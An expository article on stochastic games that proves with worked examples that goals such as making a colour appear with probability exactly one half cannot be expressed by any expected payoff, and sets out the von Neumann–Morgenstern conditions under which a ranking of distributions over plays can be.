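# Goals in stochastic games that no expected payoff can express

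## Plays, strategies and expected payoffs

A stochastic game models repeated decisions under chance. Players move through a graph of states by choosing actions, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. Computer scientists use them to design controllers. Player 1 is the controller, player 2 is an environment that may act against it, and the probabilities represent breakdowns, delays and other events that neither player chooses.

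In a game that goes on forever, the two players' strategies determine a probability distribution over infinite plays. A player's goal amounts to a ranking of these distributions. The usual way to express this ranking is to assign each play a number, called its payoff, and prefer the distribution with the higher expected payoff. Some clear goals cannot be expressed this way, such as making a warning light come on with probability exactly one half.

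### Arenas, plays and strategies

*Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) defines an arena as having finitely many states, each belonging to player 1 or player 2, and finitely many actions. Every state has at least one available action, so play can always continue. For each action a available in a state s, the arena specifies the probability δ(s, a, s′) of moving to each state s′ and assigns the move a colour. A colour is a label, such as a number, a priority level or the word "alarm". Goals are defined in terms of colours rather than states, so the same goal makes sense in every arena.

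A small arena will do for most of what follows. The game starts in s.

| State | Owner | Action | Colour | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | player 1 | wait | 1 | s |
| s | player 1 | cross | 0 | t with probability 1/2, s with probability 1/2 |
| t | player 2 | stay | 2 | t |
| t | player 2 | return | 0 | s |

A play is an infinite run through the arena: a state, an action, the next state, and so on, where every step has positive probability. A history is a finite beginning of a play that ends in a state. Reading off the colours turns a play into an infinite colour sequence. If player 1 waits once and then crosses successfully, and player 2 stays for ever after, the sequence is 1, 0, 2, 2, 2, …

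A strategy tells a player what to do after every history that ends in one of that player's states. In general it answers with a probability distribution over the available actions. Some kinds are simpler than others:

- A pure strategy never randomises. "Always wait" is pure. A strategy that does randomise somewhere is a randomised strategy.
- A memoryless strategy looks only at the current state. "Toss a fair coin between waiting and crossing, every time" is memoryless, though not pure.
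- A finite-memory strategy runs on an automaton with finitely many memory states, which changes state as the colours go by. "Wait once, then always cross" is of this kind. It needs two memory states, one for "has not waited yet" and one for "has waited".

Players can also randomise by tossing a coin once, before the game, to pick a pure strategy and then sticking to it. Main's *The Many Faces of Strategy Complexity* sets out how the two methods are related. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods produce the same distributions over plays as long as players remember everything they have seen and done. In the small arena, for example, player 1 could toss a coin before the game to choose between "always wait" and "always cross". Tossing the coin at the first move and then repeating whichever action came up has the same effect.

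If one player has a single action in every state, only the other makes choices, and the arena is a Markov decision process. Main's example is a commuter at home who can cycle to work in 30 units of time or go to the station. Each attempt to catch the train takes 5 units and succeeds with probability 1/4, and the ride takes another 5. Fixing player 2's strategy as "always stay" also turns the two-state arena into a Markov decision process.

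### From two strategies to one distribution

Let player 1 toss the fair coin at every visit to s, and let player 2 always stay. The probability of a history is then a product with two factors per step: the probability that the owner of the current state picks the action, and the probability that the action leads where it did. For a history s₀ a₁ s₁ … aₙ sₙ,

The probability P(s₀ a₁ s₁ … aₙ sₙ) of a finite play is the product of the probabilities of its n steps. The probability of step j is the probability that the owner of sⱼ₋₁ picks aⱼ after the history so far, multiplied by the probability δ(sⱼ₋₁, aⱼ, sⱼ) that this action leads to sⱼ.

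After one step there are three possible histories. "Wait, still in s" has probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. "Cross, arrive in t" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so does "cross, still in s". The three probabilities add up to 1. The longer history "wait, cross, arrive in t, stay" has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/8. At each further step, the probabilities of a history's continuations add up to the probability of that history.

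Histories are finite, but goals concern infinite plays, of which there are uncountably many. We assign each history's probability to the set of all plays that begin with that history. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, exactly one probability distribution over infinite plays agrees with all these values. Gimbert and Zielonka (2018), in *Optimal deterministic stationary strategies in perfect-information stochastic games with global preferences*, obtain the same distribution from a theorem of Ionescu Tulcea. Replacing each play with its colour sequence gives a distribution over colour sequences, and players rank these distributions.

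The probability of an infinite event usually comes from adding up the probabilities of finite pieces or taking a limit. For example, colour 1 appears only if player 1 waits before getting across, since player 2 never produces it. The first wait comes after n failed crossings with probability (1/4)ⁿ × 1/2, and summing over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives a probability of 2/3 that colour 1 ever appears. The event that the play never leaves s has probability 0, since the chance of still being there after n steps is (3/4)ⁿ. Such a play is possible, in the sense that every finite part of it has positive probability, but it contributes nothing to an expectation.

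### Rankings and payoffs

A ranking, or preference relation, is a comparison "μ is at most as good as ν" between distributions over colour sequences. It must be reflexive (every distribution is at most as good as itself) and transitive. Bouyer and colleagues also require it to be total, so any two distributions can be compared. In a two-player game with opposed interests, player 2 has the reverse ranking.

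Requiring a ranking to be total excludes some criteria, such as the overtaking criterion, which Gimbert and Zielonka include among their examples. Under this criterion, ν is at least as good as μ if, from some point on, the expected sum of rewards so far under ν never falls below that under μ. The reward sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … has running sums 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and adding a single 0 at the front changes the sums to 0, 1, 0, 1, … Each sequence is ahead at every other step, so the criterion does not rank them. Incomplete rankings are also studied in their own right, recently in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025).

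A payoff function f assigns a real number to every colour sequence. It has to be measurable, a technical condition that every payoff in common use meets, and its expectation has to exist. For bounded payoffs it always does. The payoff then induces a ranking:

μ is at most as good as ν exactly when E_μ[f] ≤ E_ν[f],

where E_μ[f] is the expected value of f when μ generates the colour sequence. Any ranking that arises this way is automatically total, because any two real numbers are comparable.

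Three payoffs cover a large part of the literature.

- The indicator of an event is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For "colour 1 appears", the sequence 1, 0, 2, 2, … gets 1 and the sequence 0, 2, 2, … gets 0.
- The discounted sum adds up numerical colours with shrinking weights: c₁ + λc₂ + λ²c₃ + …, for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1/2 the sequence 0, 2, 2, 2, … gets 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.
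- The long-run average, or mean payoff, is the limit of (c₁ + … + cₙ)/n. The same sequence gets 2, since the opening 0 washes out. The running averages of some sequences never settle down, so the formal definition takes either the highest value they keep coming back to (the limit superior) or the lowest (the limit inferior).

The expected payoffs in the small arena, with player 2 always staying and λ = 1/2, are these:

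| Player 1's strategy | "Colour 1 appears" | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always wait | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| always cross | 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| toss a fair coin every time | 2/3 | 8/5 | 2 |
| wait once, then always cross | 1 | 5/3 | 2 |

The value 8/5 is the expected discounted sum from s, written V here. From s, the next colour contributes 1/2 on average, and the play is then in s with probability 3/4 and in t with probability 1/4. From t, the discounted sum is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. So V = 1/2 + 1/2 × (3/4 × V + 1/4 × 4), which gives V = 8/5.

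Always waiting scores higher than the coin on the indicator and the discounted sum but lower on the long-run average, so which distribution is better depends on the payoff. A strategy with memory can wait once and then cross, which scores 1 on the indicator and 2 on the long-run average. No memoryless strategy achieves both scores, because one that ever crosses risks reaching t before it has waited, and one that never crosses has a long-run average of 1.

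Maximising the probability of any event is a payoff goal. For an event W, the payoff can be the indicator of W, which is 1 if W occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expectation under μ is 1 × μ(W) + 0 × (1 − μ(W)) = μ(W), so maximising the expected payoff is the same as maximising the probability of W. Such events include reaching a target, avoiding a danger, seeing a colour infinitely often, and satisfying the parity condition, a standard goal in verification that requires the largest number seen infinitely often to be even.

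Expected payoffs can also express threshold goals. In *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives*, Doyen, Gaba and Guha (2024) distinguish a payoff's expectation from its probability of reaching a given level. Main's commuter shows that the two can favour different choices. Catching the train takes four attempts on average, so the expected journey lasts 4 × 5 + 5 = 25 units, compared with 30 by bicycle. But five failures in a row, which happen with probability (3/4)⁵ or about 0.24, push the train journey beyond 30. A commuter who wants the shortest journey on average therefore takes the train, while one who wants the best chance of arriving within 30 units cycles. Both maximise an expected payoff. For the first, the payoff is minus the travel time, and for the second it is 1 if the journey takes at most 30 units and 0 otherwise.

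Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, distinguish two versions of the long-run average. The play-based version averages the colours along each play and then takes the expectation, while the step-based version takes the expected colour at each step and then averages those expectations. Only the play-based version is the expectation of a payoff, and Gimbert and Zielonka list the step-based criterion among the rankings that no payoff induces. The two versions can differ even with a single state and two actions, coloured 0 and 1. Suppose the player tosses a coin to choose the first colour, then alternates colours in blocks, with the nth block n times as long as everything before it. In every play the running average comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often, so with the limit superior the expected payoff is 1. But at each step the two colours are equally likely,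 so the step-based value is 1/2. This strategy needs unbounded memory. In a finite Markov decision process the two versions agree for every finite-memory strategy, and Bertrand and colleagues show that they also have the same optimal values and the same optimal strategies.

### Why the question needs chance

Suppose every action leads to one definite next state and both players use pure strategies. Then exactly one play results. The distribution puts all its weight on that play, the expected payoff is just the payoff of the play, and an order on plays is all that anyone needs. A payoff for such a game only has to get the order right. (Even this can fail. Ranking plays by long-run average and breaking ties by discounted sum would need a separate gap between two numbers for each of uncountably many averages, and the real line has room for only countably many such gaps. But the failure has nothing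 to do with expectations.)

When chance is involved, payoffs must rank distributions over plays as well as individual plays. Suppose the worst, middle and best of three plays have payoffs 0, 1 and 3. An even chance of the worst or the best then has an expected payoff of 1.5, which is higher than the middle play's payoff. With payoffs 0, 2 and 3, the order of the plays is the same, but the gamble now ranks below the middle play. So the order of the plays does not determine the ranking of distributions. For some rankings of distributions, no choice of payoffs gives expected values in the same order. The problem can arise even in a deterministic arena, if a player uses a randomised strategy.

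In *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2005) studied deterministic games and let players rank infinite colour sequences directly. They used rankings rather than payoffs because proofs are easier to read, exact payoff values matter only when one looks for nearly optimal strategies, and for some rankings a payoff would be artificial and counterintuitive. In their later work on stochastic games, an order on sequences was no longer enough, so they ranked probability distributions over sequences, without requiring the ranking to be total or to come from a payoff. Their theorem on when simple strategies suffice also covers those rankings.

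## A colour with probability exactly one half

Suppose player 1 wants some colour c to appear with probability exactly one half. Every distribution over plays then either hits this target or misses it, and the size of a miss makes no difference: 0.49 is as bad as 0. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues use this goal as their example of a ranking that no payoff function expresses. Write μ(c) for the probability that c appears at least once under the distribution μ. Their definition is:

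μ is at most as good as ν exactly when μ(c) ≠ 1/2 or ν(c) = 1/2.

The condition fails only when μ gives the colour probability exactly one half and ν does not. Then μ is strictly better. If both give it probability one half, or neither does, they are equally good.

We can grade each distribution 1 if it gives the colour probability exactly one half and 0 otherwise. Then μ ranks no higher than ν exactly when the grade of μ is at most the grade of ν. Comparing numbers is reflexive, transitive and total, so the ranking is too. But a payoff must assign a number to each single play, so this grade, which depends on the whole distribution, is not a payoff.

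In the two-state arena above, let c be colour 1 and let player 2 always stay. Some of player 1's strategies then compare as follows:

| Player 1's strategy | Probability of colour 1 | Exactly one half? |
|---|---|---|
| always wait | 1 | no |
| always cross | 0 | no |
| toss a fair coin every time | 2/3 | no |
| wait with probability 1/3 every time | 1/2 | yes |
| cross once, then wait for ever if still in s | 1/2 | yes |
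| toss a fair coin before the game, then always wait or always cross | 1/2 | yes |

For the fourth strategy, let P be the probability that colour 1 ever appears. From s, the player waits with probability 1/3 and tries to cross with probability 2/3. Half of the attempts to cross fail and lead back to s, so P = 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 × P, which gives P = 1/2. The fifth strategy is pure, and its randomness comes from the arena. The last three strategies produce quite different distributions, but all three are optimal for this goal.

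### Where the goal comes from

Bouyer and colleagues credit the example to Chen, Forejt and colleagues' *Playing Stochastic Games Precisely* (2012). That paper replaces the usual maximiser and minimiser with two players, Preciser and Spoiler. Preciser wants the expected value of some payoff to equal a given number x, whatever Spoiler does, and Spoiler tries to prevent this. The payoff can be a discounted sum, a total reward or the indicator of an event. If it is the indicator of "c appears" and x = 1/2, Preciser's goal is for c to appear with probability exactly one half. Chen and colleagues treat this as a game that Preciser wins or loses, while Bouyer and colleagues turn the goal into a ranking of distributions.

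Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting precision. One is the design of gambling machines. The law may set a minimum for the share of the stakes that a machine pays back on average. Paying back more cuts into profits, so the designer aims for exactly the minimum. Another is a security protocol that needs precise coin flips, such as Crowds, which hides the sender of a web request by passing the request randomly among a group of users. They also mention keeping the expected voltage in a power grid constant.

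The exact-half goal suits a coin flip better than a gambling machine. A coin biased towards heads is as unfair as one equally biased towards tails. A casino, however, breaks the law if its machine pays out too little but only loses money if it pays out too much, and it loses less on a small overpayment than on a large one. The exact goal does not distinguish between these errors. Even for the coin, it is stricter than most designers would need, because a probability of 0.4999 fails as completely as a probability of 0.

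### Why no payoff expresses it

Suppose some payoff function f did express the exact-half goal. Take a colour sequence v that contains c and a colour sequence w that does not, and consider three distributions:

- A puts all its weight on v, so A(c) = 1.
- B puts all its weight on w, so B(c) = 0.
- M is the equal mixture of A and B, so M(c) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

M hits the target while A and B miss it, so M is strictly better than both. Since f expresses the ranking, M must have a higher expected payoff than A and a higher expected payoff than B:

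E_M[f] > f(v) and E_M[f] > f(w).

But M produces v half the time and w half the time, so

E_M[f] = 1/2 × f(v) + 1/2 × f(w).

The average of two numbers cannot be larger than both of them. So no such f exists.

The same argument, with weights x and 1 − x in place of the two halves, rules out a payoff for any exact target x strictly between 0 and 1. No payoff expresses player 2's ranking either. That ranking is the reverse of player 1's, with every probability except one half being good, so if a payoff g expressed it, −g would express player 1's. The key step in the argument is the averaging, which reflects a general condition on rankings called independence.

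The proof assumes only that f assigns a real number to each of v and w. The payoff may depend on the order of the colours, on how often each one appears, or on the whole infinite play at once. A common way to fix a reward that is too simple is to give it memory. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including the reward machine, an automaton that tracks the history and chooses the reward accordingly. A reward machine can express "see colour 1, then colour 2", which a reward for single steps may not be able to. But the sum of its discounted rewards along a play is still a function of that play, so the proof also applies to reward machines.

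More memory does not help because the probability cannot be determined from a single play. In the two-state arena, the colour sequence 0, 2, 2, 2, … can come from "always cross", which does not achieve probability one half, or from "cross once, then wait", which does. A payoff must assign the sequence the same number in both cases.

A slightly longer argument shows how little payoffs can do with the probability of a colour. Take any ranking that depends only on p, the probability that c appears, and suppose a payoff f expresses it. Two plays that both contain c have p = 1, so they are equally good and f gives them the same number, say a. All plays without c likewise get one number, b. The expected payoff is then

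a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p,

a straight line in p. If a > b, a higher probability of c is better. If a < b, a lower one is better, and if a = b, all probabilities are equally good. No other ranking based on p alone has a payoff.

"As probable as possible" is therefore expressible, and the goals closest to it are not. Each row below scores a distribution by its value of p, with higher scores better:

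| Goal | p = 0 | p = 1/4 | p = 1/2 | p = 3/4 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c as probable as possible | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| c with probability at least one half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c as close to one half as possible | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| c with probability exactly one half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a pass mark, and Subramani and colleagues prove that no function of whole plays expresses a goal of this kind. A payoff favours a play by giving it a higher number than others, so making that play more probable always raises the expected payoff, even beyond the pass mark. With v and w as above, A and M both pass, so they are equally good and must have the same expected payoff. Then f(v) equals the average of f(v) and f(w), so f(v) = f(w), and A and B also have the same expected payoff, although A passes and B fails.

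The difficulty disappears in a deterministic arena if both players use pure strategies. Only one play then results, so p is 0 or 1 and never one half. All strategies are therefore equally good, which a constant payoff can express. Bouyer and colleagues remark that a preference relation only needs to order the distributions that can arise in the setting at hand.

### Constant payoffs and penalties for distance

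A constant payoff does not distinguish the strategies that give the colour probability exactly one half from the others. If every play is worth 0, every strategy maximises the expected payoff, including "always wait", which misses the goal.

Scoring each strategy by −|p − 1/2| gives the highest score, 0, when p is exactly one half, but this score is not an expected payoff. The probability p is the expectation of the indicator of "c appears", and the score applies the distance penalty after taking that expectation. A payoff would have to apply the penalty to each play before averaging. On a single play the indicator is 1 or 0, so the penalty is −|1 − 1/2| = −1/2 if c appears and −|0 − 1/2| = −1/2 if it does not, and the payoff is again constant. Squaring the distance also gives a constant payoff, −1/4.

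Subramani and colleagues draw this distinction in general. Applying an arbitrary function to the discounted reward of each play, then taking the expectation, gives exactly the orderings that payoffs on whole plays can express. Applying a function to the expectation instead gives some orderings that no payoff can express. The grade from the start of this section, which is 1 at p = 1/2 and 0 elsewhere, is a function applied to an expectation. The exact-half goal therefore depends only on one expectation, but it does not rank distributions by the size of that expectation.

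The distance penalty also changes the goal. It ranks a probability of 0.4 above 0.1, while the exact-half goal ranks them equally. If some strategy can achieve exactly one half, both goals have the same optimal strategies. If none can, the distance penalty still ranks strategies by how close their probability is to one half, while every strategy is optimal under the exact-half goal.

### The same optimal strategies without the same ranking

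For someone who only wants a good strategy, a payoff with the right optimal strategies might be enough, even if it gets the rest of the ranking wrong. Such a payoff is easy to find in some arenas. Suppose player 1 chooses once between two actions. "Draw" leads with probability 1/2 to a state that produces colour 1 for ever and with probability 1/2 to a state that produces 0 for ever. "Decline" leads straight to the second state. A player who draws with probability q sees colour 1 with probability q/2, which is at most one half. Maximising the probability of colour 1 and making it exactly one half therefore both require q = 1.

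The rankings still differ. Drawing with probability 0.8 gives colour 1 a probability of 0.4, and drawing with probability 0.2 gives it 0.1. The first is better for maximising the probability of colour 1, but the two are equally bad for the exact-half goal. No other payoff produces the exact-half ranking either, even if it only has to rank the distributions that arise in this small arena. Mixing "draw" and "decline" equally gives colour 1 a probability of 1/4, which fails the goal, so the mixture must be exactly as good as "decline". The mixture's expected payoff is the average of the other two, so "draw" and "decline" would need equal expected payoffs. But "draw" is strictly better, so its expected payoff would have to be higher.

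Subramani and colleagues count an objective as expressed only if the whole ranking of strategies is right. They argue that training an agent to find an optimal strategy is sometimes infeasible, and that an objective with the right ranking is then more likely to guide learning than one with only the right optimum. This argument fits the drawing arena poorly. The payoff with the wrong ranking improves steadily as q rises, while the exact-half ranking is flat until q reaches 1 and so gives a learner no guidance. The distinction between the two standards is sound, but the right ranking is not always the better training signal.

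Whether an expected payoff can match the goal's optimal strategies also depends on the arena. In the two-state arena, player 1 can make colour 1 certain by waiting, so maximising its probability gives one instead of the required one half. This would not matter if the goal were a probability of at least one half, because a strategy that maximises the probability meets that goal whenever any strategy does.

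A payoff designed for the two-state arena can do better. Let it be 1 for the colour sequences 0, 2, 2, 2, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and 0 for all others. If player 2 always stays, the strategy "cross once, then wait for ever if still in s" is certain to produce one of these two sequences. Any other strategy that does so differs from it only in ways that matter with probability 0, so it is essentially the only optimal strategy. Colour 1 then appears with probability one half, but only because a crossing succeeds half the time. If the chance of success were 1/3, the same strategy would still be optimal, and colour 1 would appear with probability 2/3. The payoff was built from a strategy already known to solve the problem in one particular arena.

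This payoff also excludes other strategies that give the colour probability exactly one half, such as tossing a fair coin before the game to choose between "always wait" and "always cross". No payoff can make all such strategies optimal and no others. The expected payoff of the coin toss is the average of the expected payoffs of those two strategies. If the coin toss is optimal, neither of them can do better, so neither can do worse. Both are then optimal too, even though neither gives the colour probability one half.

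In some arenas, no payoff can single out a strategy that hits the target. Take a single state with two actions, coloured 1 and 0, that both lead back to it. A pure strategy produces one definite play, in which colour 1 either appears or does not, so only a randomised strategy can make it appear with probability one half. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) proves a result about Markov decision processes that applies here. If a payoff has a finite expectation under every strategy, then each strategy's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of finitely many pure strategies. At least one of those pure strategies must do at least as well as the average. So if a strategy that hits one half is optimal for such a payoff in this arena, a pure strategy that misses it is also optimal.

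Researchers in reinforcement learning have met the same obstacle. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues study goals that minimise a convex function of how often an agent takes each action in each state, such as the distance between these frequencies and a target. They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward on states and actions has the same optimal strategies. Every such reward has an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless, but some convex goals, such as spreading visits as evenly as possible, have no such strategy. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) contains the matching result for maximising concave functions. Both results concern rewards for single steps, a narrower class than the payoffs on whole plays that the exact-half proof rules out. But the failure is stronger, because in their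 examples no such reward can match even the goal's optimal strategies.

### Payoffs that change with the strategy

A payoff that depends on the strategy can order all strategies correctly by expectation, but it is no longer a function of the play alone. Suppose every play has payoff 1 if the strategy gives the colour probability exactly one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence 0, 2, 2, 2, … then has payoff 1 under "cross once, then wait" and 0 under "always cross". Each strategy has its own payoff function, and comparing their expectations is the same as comparing the strategies' grades.

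Changing the payoff can still be useful for computation. Zahavy and colleagues turn a convex goal into a game between one algorithm that sets rewards and another that finds a good strategy for those rewards. After each round, the first algorithm adjusts the rewards based on the strategies played so far.

A simple version for the two-state arena uses the squared distance (p − 1/2)². Let p̄ be the average probability of colour 1 over all rounds so far. In the next round, plays in which colour 1 appears have payoff 1 − 2p̄, and all other plays have payoff 0. Suppose player 1 begins with "always wait", so that p̄ = 1. The payoff for colour 1 is then −1, the best reply is "always cross", and p̄ falls to 1/2. The payoff for colour 1 is now 0, so every strategy is optimal. If player 1 waits again, p̄ rises to 2/3, the payoff becomes negative, and player 1 goes back to crossing. The averages are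 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, … and converge to one half.

Each round has an ordinary payoff with a pure optimal strategy, which makes colour 1 either certain or impossible, so no strategy in this sequence gives it probability one half. The probability approaches one half when the player mixes the strategies, picking one of the rounds at random before the game and following its strategy throughout. Zahavy and colleagues prove in general that the average of the strategies approaches an optimum of the convex goal, provided both algorithms do well enough on average over the rounds.

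## The conditions a ranking must meet to be an expected payoff

No payoff expresses the exact-half goal, but payoffs can express many other rankings. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 gives the conditions that distinguish these cases. The theorem is about lotteries, which award prizes at random. In a stochastic game, the prizes are whole plays, and the lotteries are distributions over plays.

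The theorem relies on mixtures. For a number t between 0 and 1, the mixture tA + (1 − t)C gives an event W the probability t × A(W) + (1 − t) × C(W). A player can produce it by tossing a biased coin before the game to decide between two strategies. There are four conditions:

- Totality: of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
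- Independence: for every C and every t strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B exactly when tA + (1 − t)C is at least as good as tB + (1 − t)C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse. Both mixtures must give A and C positive shares.

For distributions over finitely many plays, a ranking meets all four conditions exactly when some payoff expresses it.

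Authors state these conditions differently. For continuity, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) require in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that some mixture of A and C be exactly as good as B. For independence, Hosoya (2023) requires in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* only that a strict preference survive mixing. Given the remaining conditions, these versions all lead to the same theorem.

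### From a payoff to the four conditions

Suppose a payoff f expresses a ranking and has a finite expectation under every distribution that the ranking compares. The ranking is then total and transitive, as the order of real numbers is. The other two conditions follow from the way expectations behave under mixing:

the expected payoff of tA + (1 − t)C is t × E_A[f] + (1 − t) × E_C[f].

A ranking by expected payoff satisfies independence. The distribution C contributes the same amount to the expected payoffs of tA + (1 − t)C and tB + (1 − t)C, which therefore differ by t × (E_A[f] − E_B[f]). Since t is positive, this difference has the same sign as E_A[f] − E_B[f], so mixing in C cannot change the order.

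For continuity, suppose E_A[f] > E_B[f] > E_C[f]. The mixture of A and C has the same expected payoff as B when A's share is

t* = (E_B[f] − E_C[f]) / (E_A[f] − E_C[f]),

which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Any larger share of A makes the mixture better than B, and any smaller share makes it worse. In the two-state arena, with player 2 always staying and a discount factor of 1/2, "always wait" has an expected discounted sum of 2, the fair coin at every visit has 8/5, and "always cross" has 4/3. The break-even share is (8/5 − 4/3) / (2 − 4/3) = 0.4. A player who commits to waiting for ever with probability 0.4 and to always crossing with probability 0.6 therefore does exactly as well as one who tosses the fair coin every time.

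These arguments use only the fact that a mixture's expected payoff is the weighted average of the expected payoffs of its parts. So any score on distributions that averages in this way produces a ranking that meets all four conditions. When there are infinitely many plays, some of these scores are not the expectation of any payoff.

### From the four conditions to a payoff

The proof in the other direction constructs f. Take three colour sequences from the two-state arena. "Across" is 0, 2, 2, 2, …, "waiting" is 1, 1, 1, …, and "stuck" is 0, 0, 0, …. The play is stuck if player 1 always crosses and player 2 always returns. Suppose player 1 ranks the three sequences in that order, from best to worst, and that the full ranking of distributions meets the four conditions.

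We can set f(across) = 1 and f(stuck) = 0. To find f(waiting), we compare waiting with a gamble that gives across with probability p and stuck otherwise. If player 1 finds the gamble worse than waiting at p = 0.5, better at p = 0.7, and as good at p = 0.6, then f(waiting) = 0.6.

There can be only one such p, because a larger chance of across always makes the gamble better. For example, the gambles with p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 both give across with probability at least 0.5 and stuck with probability at least 0.3. They differ only in the remaining 0.2, which goes to stuck in the first gamble and to across in the second. Across is better than stuck, so by independence the second gamble is better.

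A break-even point also has to exist. As p, the chance of getting across, rises from 0 to 1, the gamble changes from worse than waiting to better than waiting at some boundary p*. If the gamble were strictly better than waiting at p*, then by continuity it would still be better at a slightly smaller p, and p* would not be the boundary. The same reasoning rules out the gamble being strictly worse at p*, so the two must be equally good there.

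The payoffs now order all other distributions over the three plays. Compare these two:

| | Across | Waiting | Stuck | Expected f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| E | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |

By independence, replacing waiting in E with the equally good gamble does not change how good E is. The 0.5 chance of waiting becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for across and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for stuck, so E is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 chance of across and a 0.45 chance of stuck. E is therefore better than D, which has only a 0.5 chance of across. For any distribution over finitely many plays, making all the replacements leaves a gamble between the best and worst play. The chance of the best play in that gamble is the sum of p(v) × f(v) over the plays v, which is the expected payoff.

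*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds a utility for four outcomes in the same way. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof of the theorem with similar steps. Two claims are about larger shares of the better option, two are about replacing one option with an equally good one, and one gives the break-even point.

A ranking of infinitely many plays may have no best or worst play, but any two plays of different quality can serve as reference points. Here, across has payoff 1 and stuck has payoff 0. Suppose a fourth play is better than across, and across is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/4 chance of the fourth play and a 3/4 chance of stuck. Then the fourth play's payoff f satisfies 1 = 1/4 × f, so f = 4. Suppose a fifth play is worse than stuck, and stuck is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of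 across and a 2/3 chance of the fifth play. Then the fifth play's payoff f satisfies 0 = 1/3 + 2/3 × f, so f = −1/2. If all plays are equally good, a constant payoff works.

### Scale and shift

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two reference plays was arbitrary. Any other payoff g for the same ranking must also make waiting exactly as good as the gamble, so

g(waiting) = 0.6 × g(across) + 0.4 × g(stuck).

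Setting g(across) = 20 and g(stuck) = 10 gives g(waiting) = 16. In general, g = a × f + b for some constants a > 0 and b. The theorem therefore determines the payoff except for its scale and zero point, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Keeping the plays in order is not enough. Squaring f preserves their order but lowers E's expected payoff to 1/4 + 1/2 × 0.36 = 0.43, below D's 0.5.

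Every valid payoff gives the same ratios between differences in value. For example, waiting always lies 60% of the way from stuck to across. Bowling and colleagues show how to state such facts without numbers. "A is better than B by as much as C is better than D" means that an equal mixture of A and D is as good as an equal mixture of B and C. They use this to state the extra condition under which a payoff breaks down into rewards for single steps.

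### Distributions over infinitely many plays

The construction replaces plays one at a time, so it finishes only if the distribution is over finitely many plays. Strategies in a stochastic game often lead to infinitely many possible plays. For example, "always cross", against a player 2 who always stays, can succeed at the first attempt, the second, the third and so on, and each of these is a different play.

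Even in this case, the four conditions guarantee an expected payoff for distributions on finitely many plays. As Hosoya explains, Herstein and Milnor proved in 1953 that a ranking with these properties has a real-valued score U, where the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. The payoff f(v) is then U(v), the score of getting play v for certain. But Spinu and Wakker (2012) point out in *Expected Utility without Continuity* that finite mixtures of single plays never produce a distribution with infinite support. So the scores of single plays do not determine the scores of such distributions.

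An endless coin toss shows the problem. Take the arena with a single state and two actions, coloured 1 and 0, and let the player toss a fair coin at every step. The first n colours follow any given pattern with probability (1/2)ⁿ, so each individual play has probability 0. Now score a distribution μ by the probability it places outside single plays of positive probability:

U(μ) = 1 − the sum of μ(v) over all plays v with μ(v) > 0.

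A player who tosses a fair coin for every move scores 1. A pure strategy in this arena produces one play with probability 1 and scores 0. Suppose a player tosses a coin before the game, then tosses a fair coin for every move if the first toss was heads, or always plays 0 if it was tails. This player scores 1/2.

Under this score, a mixture gets the weighted average of its parts' scores, because the probability of each individual play averages in the same way. The ranking therefore meets all four conditions, but no payoff expresses it. Each individual play scores 0, so all plays are equally good, and a payoff would have to give them all the same number k. The endless coin would then also have expected payoff k, although it is strictly better than any individual play.

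In the two-state arena, the same score depends on player 2. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin at every visit to s. If player 2 always stays in t, then with probability 1 the play has a finite opening followed by 2s forever. There are only countably many such colour sequences and their probabilities add up to 1, so the score is 0. If player 2 always returns to s, the coin tosses continue forever and no colour sequence has positive probability, so the score is 1.

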